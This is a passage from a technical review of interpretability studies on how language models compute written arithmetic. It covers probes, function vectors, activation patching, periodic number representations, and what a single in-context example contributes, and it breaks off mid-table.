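To train a linear probe, researchers collect hidden states from many problems, label each one with a quantity such as the first operand or a carry, and fit a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from the state. They then test it on new problems. Because the probe doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix, it can detect information that the logit lens misses, but training can also make it rely on other patterns that correlate with the label.

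### Function vectors

Patching usually copies a state from one prompt, whereas a function vector is an average over many prompts that researchers can add to a new run. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) credits Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) with discovering the idea concurrently. (*In-Context Algebra*, whose first author is also called Todd, is a separate paper.) The basic method has four steps.

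1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Take prompts from which the model can't work out the task, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads by their average effect.
3. Add up the averaged outputs of the highest-ranked heads.
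4. Add this sum to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, and measure the accuracy.

If ā is a head's average output and A the set of selected heads, the vector is

$$v = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar a_{\ell j}$$

where ℓ is the layer and j the head's number in that layer.

In step 2, the original method shuffles the answers among the examples. The add-3 prompt "5→8, 1→4, 2→" would become "5→4, 1→8, 2→". The numbers stay the same but the rule is gone, so a head that restores the answer 5 probably carries information about the rule. This method would work less well for studying the form of the answer in written sums, because "1+3+4=15" still shows that a numeral should follow. Heads that carry only the form would get low scores.

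Polyakov and colleagues adapt the recipe to written sums. They describe step 2 as a test on prompts without examples in their main text, but on prompts with examples in their appendix. They add up the outputs of 30 heads for Pythia-12B and 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, and compare the result with a vector from randomly chosen heads. This comparison is necessary because adding almost any vector may change the model's output. For add-k, Hu and colleagues choose the heads by optimisation instead of ranking them one at a time.

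Averaging removes most of what differs between the prompts, such as the operands of a particular example. What remains could still be a rule, an answer format or both, and we can't tell which from an improvement in accuracy. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads with the largest causal effects to the heads whose outputs stay most similar when the same concept appears in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads of each kind barely overlap. So a vector can be good at making a model perform a task without being the model's most general representation of that task.

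Individual logits can tell us more about what a vector contains. Ye and colleagues add one head's output to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3, and record how the logit of every digit from 0 to 9 changes. They repeat this for each input digit. If the head wrote the complete rule "add one", the logit of 4 should rise for input 3 and the logit of 8 for input 7. If it merely favoured numerals, all ten logits would rise.

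### Readable information that the model may not use

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested what can be inferred about intermediate values from probe results. One experiment used copies of word problems that differed in a single digit, so any difference between two copies' states at the last prompt token must come from that digit. A probe that compared such copies identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79 to 88% in three models. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, scored 12 to 27%, when guessing would give 10%. Even with about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52%.

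A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, at least when the questions vary in wording. On bare additions, where only the numbers changed, ordinary probes recovered both operands with 96 to 100% accuracy. Prompts like "6+6+3=" are closer to these bare additions than to questions with varied wording.

A probe may predict the sum of two numbers fairly well even if the model hasn't added them, because the state it reads may contain traces of both. In Merin's experiments, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a readable trace at the last token. Merin therefore checks whether a probe for the sum does better than it could if the state held only separate copies of the inputs. Another check uses pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, since a general mixture of two numbers can make their sum and their difference equally readable.

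The clearest case of information that can be read from a model's state at a token but isn't used there comes from a geography question. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires the country but never names it. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. But replacing the whole state at that token with the state from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer through layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts.

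Merin also tested arithmetic problems in which the model must first find b from two digits, then add it to or subtract it from a number k. When the model answered directly, a probe predicted b from the state at the question's last token with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common value. Replacing that state did not change the answer.

To look for b in other places, Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of k and b, such as 1+5 and 2+4. If the model carried b forward separately, putting the 4 from the second problem into the first should produce 1+4=5, which is the answer to neither problem. Replacing the states at all five positions between the equation for b and the position just before the answer produced the predicted number in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the operand's own token did so in 88 to 90%, which shows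 that the test could detect a number the model was using.

The five positions may still contain something useful. In pairs with the same k and different answers, replacing the states at these positions gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. Merin regards this result as unclear because the states could hold a weak form of the answer or copies of the inputs. The results are also limited to single-digit problems in one model. In another model, Ouro-1.4B, Merin found a faintly readable intermediate sum. Changing it altered the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random change, so it remains unresolved whether the model uses the sum.

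Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to control the carries in written addition at two training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. Changing the model's internal state along the probe's direction did not make the answer with the opposite carry noticeably more likely.

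Dalton also tried two methods that exchange states between a problem with a carry and one without. In 25+18=43, for example, the units column carries a 1, so removing only that carry should make the model write 33. The actual tests used longer numbers and took place while the model wrote out its working. An alignment search, which trains a procedure to find the part of a state to exchange, produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs at the earlier training stage and 12.5% at the later one. Activation patching over eight tokens never produced it in 64 pairs.

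These failures are weaker evidence than Merin's that the model doesn't use the information. Merin could compare the ineffective replacements with others that changed the answer almost every time, whereas none of Dalton's interventions on internal states reliably changed a carry. As Dalton points out, the model may spread the carry over more tokens and layers than the patches covered, or store it in a nonlinear form. It may also calculate without separate carries.

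The methods can also differ on the layer at which an answer appears. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compared patching with the logit lens on multiplication problems such as 7×24=168 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. He took states at the equals sign and the digits of the answer and inserted them into runs on other problems. In some tests, he averaged the states over many problems with the same result. When he inserted states at layer 20, the model rarely gave the answer to the problem they came from. The probability of that answer rose between layers 22 and 24, and by layer 24 the inserted states fully determined the output. In the logit lens, the answer had barely begun to appear at layer 24.

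A linear probe for the answer's digits erred in the other direction, since it was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20. Batson doubts that the model has done the multiplication by layer 5, and suspects that the probe picks up information that attention has already brought to the position. Merin's experiments give some support to the timing from patching, since replacing the operands' own tokens in the same model had almost no effect after layer 23 on the two-step problems answered directly.

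## How models calculate a written sum

An in-context example can change a model's answer to "6+6+3=" only by changing some step between the operands and the prediction. Researchers have traced these steps mainly in GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B, mostly with prompts that contain no examples. They largely agree on where the operands and the answer appear in the model, but not on how the model computes the answer from the operands.

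### From the operands to the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to trace how the 28-layer GPT-J solves two-number problems. They patched the output of one MLP or attention module at a time between two questions that differed only in their operands, such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and "How much is 40 plus 12?", and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the first question's answer. Each prompt also contained two solved examples of the same operation so that the model would solve enough of the problems.

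The first layer's MLP had a large effect at the operands. The attention modules in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects at the last token. But a module can have a large effect because it carries the operands or because it carries the answer. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Copying the answer from one run into the other should change very little, since both lead to 32, while copying an operand still changes something.

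The attention modules had their largest effects in the same layers as before, so they seem to carry operands. The late MLPs lost most of their influence. The table shows the share of the MLPs' total effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from MLPs in the second half of the model at the last token.

| Model | Different answers (%) | Same answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 40.2 | 4.4 |
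| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8 | 4.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 36.1 | 7.5 |

The late MLPs also mattered less when the model only had to find a number in the prompt, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?". Their share there was 8.7%, so they don't contribute equally to every prediction of a number.

The two prompts in each pair differed only in their operands, so these experiments couldn't detect what the two examples contributed. They show how information about operands and answers moves through a model when the prompt already contains examples.

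In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little exchange between tokens a model needs to solve a sum without in-context examples. They restricted Llama-3-8B in three stages, with layers counted from 0.

1. After layers 0 to 14, they replaced the state at each token with an average over many other sums that had the same token in the same place. For the second 6 in "6+6+3=", this average covers sums like 41+6+77, so it can't contain the partial sum 12.
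2. In layers 15 and 16, they let the last token read from all the others. The other tokens could read only themselves and the start-of-text marker.
3. In the remaining layers, the last token could also read only itself and the start-of-text marker.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. Llama-3-8B can collect all three operands at the last token within two layers and do the whole sum there, so it doesn't have to add 6 and 6 at the second 6 and pass on the result.

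Layers 15 and 16 also matter in the unrestricted model. When Mamidanna and colleagues prevented the last token from reading the operands and operators in layer 15 alone, accuracy dropped sharply on every type of problem. Doing the same in layer 16 lowered accuracy on all but two types. The restricted model still got 95.5% of additions right after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers. Three of the most important heads each read a different operand.

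The result holds less well for other operations and models. The restricted Llama-3-8B solved 71.0% of the multiplications that the full model solved, and the restricted Llama-3.1-8B solved only 50.3%. GPT-J needed a longer transfer period, from layer 9 to layer 16, and even then solved only 64.7% of the two-number additions that the full model solved.

The restricted Llama-3-8B's accuracy also depended on how the sum was worded. It handled "The sum of A and B is" perfectly, but solved only 0.5% of additions in a short word problem and 0.1% of those in a line of Python. In these formats, the model has to infer the calculation from the text, which seems to require passing information between tokens in earlier layers. A prompt with a solved example might require this too, but Mamidanna and colleagues didn't test one.

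The averaged states can still encode that the prompt is a three-number addition, because all the sums in an average have the same operators and layout. If an in-context example helps by making this clearer, it could do so well before layer 15.

### Numbers as positions on circles

A model that adds numbers could store them along a single direction in its internal states, with larger numbers further along. Several models also store numbers using periodic features, whose values repeat at regular intervals. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it indicates the last digit. A feature with period 2 indicates whether the number is even or odd.

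In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found Fourier features in GPT-2-XL. They first fine-tuned the model on additions of numbers up to 260, which raised its accuracy to 99.74%. The main experiments used single questions without examples, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". Using the logit lens, they found that the model's prediction between layers 20 and 30 was often within 10 of the right answer but rarely exact.

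They then used Fourier analysis to split each component's contribution to the number logits into waves. Slow waves raised the logits of all numbers of roughly the right size. Fast waves, with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the logits of numbers with the right remainder when divided by the period. For 15+93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, while the attention module in layer 40 contributed mainly waves with periods 5 and 10. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final logits peaked at 108.

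These features seem to come from the model's general training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, it used only the slow waves and was less accurate. Starting instead with the token embeddings of a pre-trained model brought its accuracy to 100%. So an ability to add can depend on how a model learned to represent numbers long before it saw the prompt. (Hu and colleagues also find a periodic code for the unstated number in add-k, which the model has to infer from examples.)

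Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. Their prompts contained a short instruction but no examples. For GPT-J, the prompt was "Output ONLY a number." followed by a sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They model the state for a number a as

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

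where the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's states. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle. Together with the first entry, which grows steadily with a, a circle becomes a spiral, or helix.

Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On a circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 38 is at the same angle as 8 (288 degrees) and 47 is at the same angle as 7 (252 degrees). These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 degrees after subtracting a full turn. Since 180 divided by 36 is 5, the sum 38+47 ends in 5.

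The circle with period 100 gives 306 degrees for the same sum, which corresponds to 85. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a small error in the stored angle can give the wrong number. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. A model can therefore use the period-100 circle to find the approximate size of the sum and the period-10 circle to find its last digit.

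The model stores cosines and sines, not the angles themselves, so it can't simply add them. It would need something like the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 288 and 252 degrees, the right side is 0.309 × (−0.309) − (−0.951) × (−0.951) = −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the overall procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers. They describe it in GPT-J as follows.

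1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a+b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this new helix and raise the logit of the answer.

To check whether the model uses the helix, they patched in the fitted version of a state instead of the state itself. Copying the full state of the first operand from another run raised the logit of that run's answer by at most 8.34. The fitted helix, which has nine adjustable quantities, raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial of similar size raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the fitted helix's effect can't be explained by the formula being flexible enough to match anything.

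The third step has the weakest support. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 look increasingly like the helix for a+b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two angles. They suspect the models use a trigonometric identity like the one above. The helix for a+b also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses other methods as well.

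GPT-J's mistakes fit this account fairly well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so for 38+47, 75 and 95 tend to have high logits along with the correct answer, 85. A forgotten carry would also produce 75, but then answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they weren't.

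### Many neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain the same kind of sum without appealing to a single procedure. They studied Llama-3-8B in most detail and left examples out of the prompts so that they wouldn't mistake a component that processes examples for one that calculates. They used only problems that the model solved.

Their circuit for addition needs only six attention heads. One in layer 15 reads the second operand, and one in layer 16 reads the first. Mamidanna and colleagues found the same two heads by a different method. Another head, in layer 2, reads the operator. This is consistent with the finding that the last token doesn't need information from other tokens until layer 15, because the averaged states in that experiment preserved the operator.

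About 200 MLP neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough at the last token to keep most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues recorded when each neuron was active and which numbers it made more likely. For instance, a neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it therefore raises the logit of 158, along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to results with a certain remainder, to operands with certain digits, or to two equal operands. The researchers call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

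For 38+47, a neuron for results in the eighties and another for results ending in 5 would together identify 85. In the real model, many neurons contribute, and no single one has to determine the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts to which the neuron contributed most, so the match can be loose. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at activation patterns.

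The ablation results are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Disabling neurons from several rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

Much of this fits the periodic account. A neuron that responds to all results ending in 5 behaves like a feature with period 10, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 resembles the slow waves in GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part but consider the periodic account incomplete, because many neurons follow other kinds of rules.

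The accounts differ on what happens before these neurons become active. In the Clock account, GPT-J first builds one representation of the sum, which later neurons read. The bag of heuristics account has no such step. But a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 must get information about the result from the two operands, and Nikankin and colleagues don't explain in detail how. The Clock account is more complete on this point, at least for GPT-J. For Llama-3-8B, the evidence for many separate rules is stronger, and Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves say that the Clock could be one of several methods in the same model.

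Findings about the role of attention also differ. Zhou and colleagues found that in GPT-2-XL, the attention modules mainly supply the fast waves and the MLPs the slow ones. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs didn't affect accuracy. In GPT-J, by contrast, MLPs do most of the computation, and the attention heads that output information about the sum get it mostly from earlier MLPs. Both descriptions may be right, since the models differ in size and training, and only GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition.

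### When the answer becomes readable

The results for Llama-3-8B can be put in order by layer, again counting from 0. All of them come from prompts without examples.

| Layer | Finding | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | MLP neurons at the operands respond to size and last digit | Nikankin and colleagues |
| 15–16 | heads copy the operands to the last token | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| 16 | linear probes begin to find the answer at the last token | Nikankin and colleagues |
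| about 24 | the answer is often among the top three in the logit lens | Mamidanna and colleagues |

The model first represents the numerical properties of each operand, then moves the operands to the last token, and then the answer gradually becomes readable. The calculation probably happens somewhere between layers 16 and 24. The probes may at first pick up traces of the two operands, which arrive at layer 16, and the logit lens may detect the answer late. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the answer for eight layers without using it.

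An in-context example could help by changing how early layers process the prompt, which operands the attention heads fetch, or which late neurons become active. It could also raise the logits of numerals at the end, after the model has already computed the right number.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model that solves a sum in one format but fails it in another must have what it needs for that sum in its weights. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared sums written as bare equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. None of the prompts contained examples.

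The differences were largest for multiplication. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 2,520 pairs of numbers.

| Model | Symbols | Python | Word problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The smallest model fails most multiplications written as bare equations but solves most of them when they are written as code. Its score on bare equations is therefore a poor measure of how well it can multiply.

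Naganna and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible. For each format, they ranked the neurons in layer 16 and above by their effect on the answer at the last token, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Disabling these shared neurons quickly reduced performance in every format, while disabling random ones had little effect. In Llama-3-8B, the shared neurons for addition tended to follow the same types of rule in each format, although only 53.9% had exactly the same set of labels in all three.

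In their main experiment, Naganna and colleagues took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mainly from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit.

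This conclusion is plausible, but the patch may simply insert the answer. Many of the copied neurons raise the logits of particular numbers, and in the successful run the model has already computed the answer from the same operands. Copying the activity from a different sum would help test this. If neuron activity from 38+47 makes the model answer 85 to 21+14, those neurons carry the answer. The paper describes such a test with mismatched operands, but discusses only the results for random neurons.

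So the repairs show that the failed run lacked the right activity in these neurons and that nothing later in the model prevented the right answer. They don't show why the activity was wrong. The model may have missed an operand, chosen the wrong operation or never started to calculate. One clue is that the restricted Llama-3-8B handled equations but not word problems or code. If the late neurons are the same in all formats, the formats probably differ more in how the model interprets the prompt and brings the information to the last token.

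GPT-J's addition score can depend heavily on the prompt alone. The model had the largest gap between zero-shot and few-shot addition in the earlier comparison, but its zero-shot score came from one way of phrasing the question.

| Prompt for GPT-J-6B | Examples | Correct (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a question in words | none | 1.6 | Razeghi and colleagues |
| a+b= | none | 55.9 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
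| Output ONLY a number. a+b= | none | 80.5 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| a question in words | two | 88.2 | Razeghi and colleagues |

The ranges of numbers differ a little between these tests, and the scoring may too, so small differences in accuracy aren't meaningful. But the rise from 1.6% to 80.5%, without any examples, is far too large to come from these variations. GPT-J could already add most two-digit numbers, and a better prompt brought out most of this ability. Even with the instruction to output only a number, a sizeable minority of its remaining errors weren't numbers.

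The same applies to Llama-3.1-8B. Without examples, it solved only 30.0% of Polyakov and colleagues' three-number problems, but 99.8% of the additions of three numbers up to 100 in Mamidanna and colleagues' *All for One*, so having three operands doesn't by itself explain the low score. One small difference is that the three-number prompts in *All for One* end with a space after the equals sign, which might itself make a numeral more likely.

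None of these studies compares the internal states for the same sum with and without an example, but two come close for GPT-J. With two examples in the prompt, Stolfo and colleagues found that attention brings in the operands in layers 11 to 18 and that the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 add most of the information about the answer. Without examples, Kantamneni and Tegmark found heads that fetch the operands, mostly in layers 9 to 14, and MLPs that turn the sum into an answer from layer 19 on. The methods and prompts differ, so the exact layers aren't comparable. Still, GPT-J seems to calculate the sum in much the same way in both cases, so examples are more likely to help it start this calculation or output the result than to give it a different way to add.

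## What one example adds when the operation is written out

One example considerably raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on problems like "6+6+3=", even though the query already shows the operation. Polyakov and colleagues tried to find out which part of the example was responsible. They conclude that the model mainly follows the example's pattern, especially how its result is written, and that the correctness of its arithmetic matters less. They have good evidence that notation matters, but much weaker evidence that it matters more than correctness, because of how they selected the problems and what their patching effects can measure.

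The problems are three-number calculations written in numerals or English words, though Llama-3.1-8B was given only numerals. The example and the query always have different sets of operands. Polyakov and colleagues kept a phrasing only if the model solved at least 20% of 60 trial problems with it. Pythia-12B passed with all seven phrasings they list, but OPT-6.7B passed with only three, two of them multiplications, so its results mostly describe how it multiplies small numbers.

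The selection contains only problems that a model failed without the example and solved with it, so accuracy is 0% without the example and 100% with it. If an edit to the example lowers accuracy to 40%, the edited example keeps 40% of the original's benefit.

### From the example's result to the answer position

In Pythia-12B, copying the whole residual stream from the run with the example had a large effect at the example's result token in early layers, and an even larger effect at the answer position in later layers. The late effect is unsurprising, since a patch there replaces nearly everything that determines the next token. The early effect is more informative because it suggests that the useful information starts at the 8 in "1+3+4=8". The published map has no row for the full stop after the 8, which could also carry information from the example to the query.

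Polyakov and colleagues then patched one module at a time. The first layer's MLP had an average effect of 3.16 logits at the result token, which would multiply the right answer's odds against the original wrong answer by about 24. It also had clear effects at the example's operands and operators. The attention modules had much smaller effects, mainly in the second layer.

The first-layer MLP output behind this effect can carry only very simple information. Because Pythia's MLPs and attention heads work in parallel, the first layer's MLP reads only the token's embedding, so its output at the 8 is the same for any 8 in any text. It can't encode that the 8 is a result, that it follows 1+3+4 or that it is correct. In the patched run, the model gets this output in the middle of padding, with no other trace of the example. Since the effect is still large, a sign of a lone number before the query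 is enough to shift the model strongly towards the right answer.

Attention heads still have to carry this information to the end of the prompt. To find these heads, Polyakov and colleagues patched the first layer's MLP at the result token together with the attention module of one later layer. The joint effects were larger at every position in the example and peaked at the result token in layers 4 to 6. But every joint patch includes the MLP patch, so we would expect larger effects even if the attention modules added nothing, and Polyakov and colleagues don't mention subtracting the MLP's own effect. The peak is better evidence that attention contributes, since the MLP patch is the same in every run.

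The four models went through different tests, so the evidence for the route isn't equally complete for each.

| Model | Largest number | Tests of the route | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 20 | patching of the residual stream and of single modules, circuit search | first-layer MLP at the result token, then the answer position |
| MPT-7B | 20 | patching of single modules | similar, but the strongest MLP effect is in the second layer |
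| OPT-6.7B | 20 | information flow routes | layers up to about 12 to 19 process the result token, and the information then goes straight to the answer position |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 999 | patching of the residual stream, information flow routes | the result token matters through the middle layers, and the query's operators matter too |

All four models use the example's result token early. Polyakov and colleagues couldn't patch MPT-7B's residual stream with their software, so their results don't show how the information reaches the answer position in that model. They suggest that MPT-7B's peak lies one layer later because its first attention module passes information to the second MLP. This may be because the model represents positions differently, but they didn't test either explanation.

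Llama-3.1-8B differs more, because patching its residual stream also had larger effects at the query's plus signs and other operators. The example therefore seems to change how the model processes the operation in the query, before anything reaches the final "=". The query's operands reach the answer position in layers 14 to 16, about where Nikankin and colleagues found heads that fetch the operands of two-number sums. The larger numbers in Llama's problems could contribute to the difference from Pythia, since no model was tested on both sets of problems.

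Polyakov and colleagues also used edge attribution patching to find the 50 attention heads and MLPs in Pythia-12B that contribute most to solving the problem when the prompt includes an example. They repeated the search using only the activations at the example's result token. The two resulting circuits shared 56% of their connections, while circuits for the example's other tokens shared at most 22% with the full one. The circuit for the result token mostly ended at the MLP in layer 11, but the full circuit continued through all the layers.

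The gap between 56% and 22% supports the special role of the result token, although both figures come from gradient estimates. Some of the connections also need checking, because the paper describes the most influential heads as being in the first layer and connecting directly to that layer's MLP, but in Pythia's parallel design an MLP doesn't receive output from heads in its own layer.

A further test began both prompts with a sentence asking the model to perform the arithmetic calculations. The pattern of effects in Pythia-12B's residual stream stayed similar. A request to calculate therefore doesn't replace the example, perhaps because it doesn't specify whether the answer should be "15" or "fifteen".

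### Edits to the example

To separate the effects of notation from those of arithmetic, Polyakov and colleagues changed parts of the example and measured Pythia-12B's accuracy on the selected problems. The last column shows the patching effect of the first layer's MLP at the example's result token.

| Example | Change | Accuracy (%) | Patching effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1+3+4=8 | none | 100 | 3.16 |
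| alpha+house+x=8 | operands replaced by other symbols | 69.4 | – |
| 1+3+4=15 | wrong number | 37.4 | 2.53 |
| 1+3+4=eight | right number in the other notation | 30.6 | 1.53 |
| 1+3+4=fifteen | wrong number in the other notation | 29.2 | 1.38 |
| 1+3+4=x | no number | 0 | 0.71 |

The table shows the changes for queries in numerals. For queries in words, the notations are reversed.

The example's result matters much more than its operands. Pythia-12B still solved more than two thirds of the problems when the operands were nonsense and the example contained no calculation. It solved none when the result was a letter or an unrelated word, the same as with no example. This is probably because "=x" leads the model to put another symbol after the query's equals sign, though the paper doesn't list the outputs.

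Accuracy also fell sharply when the example gave its result in the wrong notation, and the model often answered in an inconsistent format. After "1+3+4=eight", it may have answered "fifteen" to "6+6+3=", which the scoring would count as wrong. If so, the model calculated correctly and the example changed only how it wrote the answer. This is good evidence that the example sets the notation, but the 30.6% accuracy then underestimates how often the model found the right number.

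In other models too, examples can convey an unfamiliar notation. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested arithmetic with unusual digits and separators, and asked for answers in the same style as the input. It reports that two examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60%.

But notation can affect more than the final output. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models solved about 97% of problems in numerals and only 17 to 38% in verbal formats. Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to solve a verbal problem when the problem engaged the circuit for numerals more strongly. This held when the researchers matched the samples for accuracy across formats. So an example in words might help with a query in words by giving the model better access to its usual calculation, as well as by showing the form of the answer.

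### Notation compared with correctness

Polyakov and colleagues conclude that consistent notation matters more than correct arithmetic. Their accuracy evidence is a 6.8-point difference, between 37.4% with a wrong number and 30.6% with the wrong notation. They don't report how many problems remained after the selection. If the two measurements were independent, the difference would be about twice its standard error with 420 problems. With 100 problems, it would be about equal to its standard error and could easily be chance.

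The patching effects differ more clearly, at 2.53 and 1.53. But if the experiments with altered examples used the same procedure as the original one, these effects can't show whether the example's result is correct. The run that receives the patch has only padding where "1+3+4=" would be, and the first-layer MLP's output depends only on the result token, so nothing in that run makes 15 a wrong result. The drop from 3.16 to 2.53 must then come from the difference between the two sets of result numbers. For instance, the right results might on average be closer to the queries' answers than the wrong ones.

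The patching effects support the claim about notation, because the MLP's output can differ between "8" and "eight". But they track accuracy poorly. After the change to a wrong number, 80% of the patching effect remained but only 37% of the accuracy. MPT-7B's patching effects fell in the same order as Pythia's, but the paper gives no accuracies for MPT-7B with altered examples.

Accuracy is therefore the better test of whether the example's answer needs to be correct. When that answer was a wrong number in the right notation and position, Pythia-12B lost 62.6% of the example's benefit. If the model needed only the form of the answer, a wrong number should have worked nearly as well as the right one.

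The damage may not come from the example being wrong either, because changing 8 to 15 also makes it a different example. Polyakov and colleagues selected problems that the model solved with one particular example, and they report no control with a different correct example, such as "5+4+6=15". The model might also fail many of the selected problems when given such an example.

We can estimate how much this could matter from Pythia-12B's overall accuracy, 28.3% without an example and 52.1% with one. If examples never spoil a problem that the model already solves, the share of failures they repair is

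$$\frac{52.1 - 28.3}{100 - 28.3} \approx 33\%$$

If examples do spoil some, the share is higher. If chance determines which failures a given example repairs, a second correct example would repair only about 33% of the selected problems, slightly fewer than the example with the wrong number. At the other extreme, if success depends only on the query, a second correct example would repair all of them. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so the loss from wrong arithmetic could be anything from nothing to 62.6 points.

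The choice of wrong numbers is another problem. In the paper's illustration, the query is "6+6+3=" and the wrong result is 15, which is the query's answer, so a model that copied the number would be right. This may be an accident of the illustration, but the paper doesn't specify how the wrong numbers were chosen or whether the query's answer was excluded.

Other studies also show that correct mathematical examples can differ in how much they help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to solved word problems without changing their solutions or answers. When every example contained irrelevant numbers, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 69.6% on simple problems and from 50.5% to 28.2% on complex ones. The 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy hardly changed. Since one correct example can be much worse than another, at least for some models, Polyakov and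 colleagues' experiment needs the missing control.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) replaced the numbers in examples with written-out reasoning with Greek letters, so an example might say that Shawn started with α toys and give a letter as its answer. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model still solved 25.7% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 27.4% after the original examples and 10.1% when it answered directly. Deleting the numbers altogether removed the benefit.

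Differences in prompts and model size may explain the apparent contrast with Pythia-12B's 0% after "1+3+4=x". The word problems came with several examples and full sentences, which show that the letters stand for quantities in the question. In Polyakov's prompt, the result is the only token that shows what should follow the equals sign. PaLM-62B is also about five times as large as Pythia-12B, which may make the letters less likely to disrupt its answers.

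### Function vectors for the form of the answer

If an example mostly supplies a pattern, a vector averaged over many examples should replace it. Polyakov and colleagues tested this by adding function vectors at the answer position of prompts without examples. They used new problems, which they did not filter by whether the model solved them, and built separate vectors for numerals and words.

| Model and notation | No example (%) | With the vector (%) | One example (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
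| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
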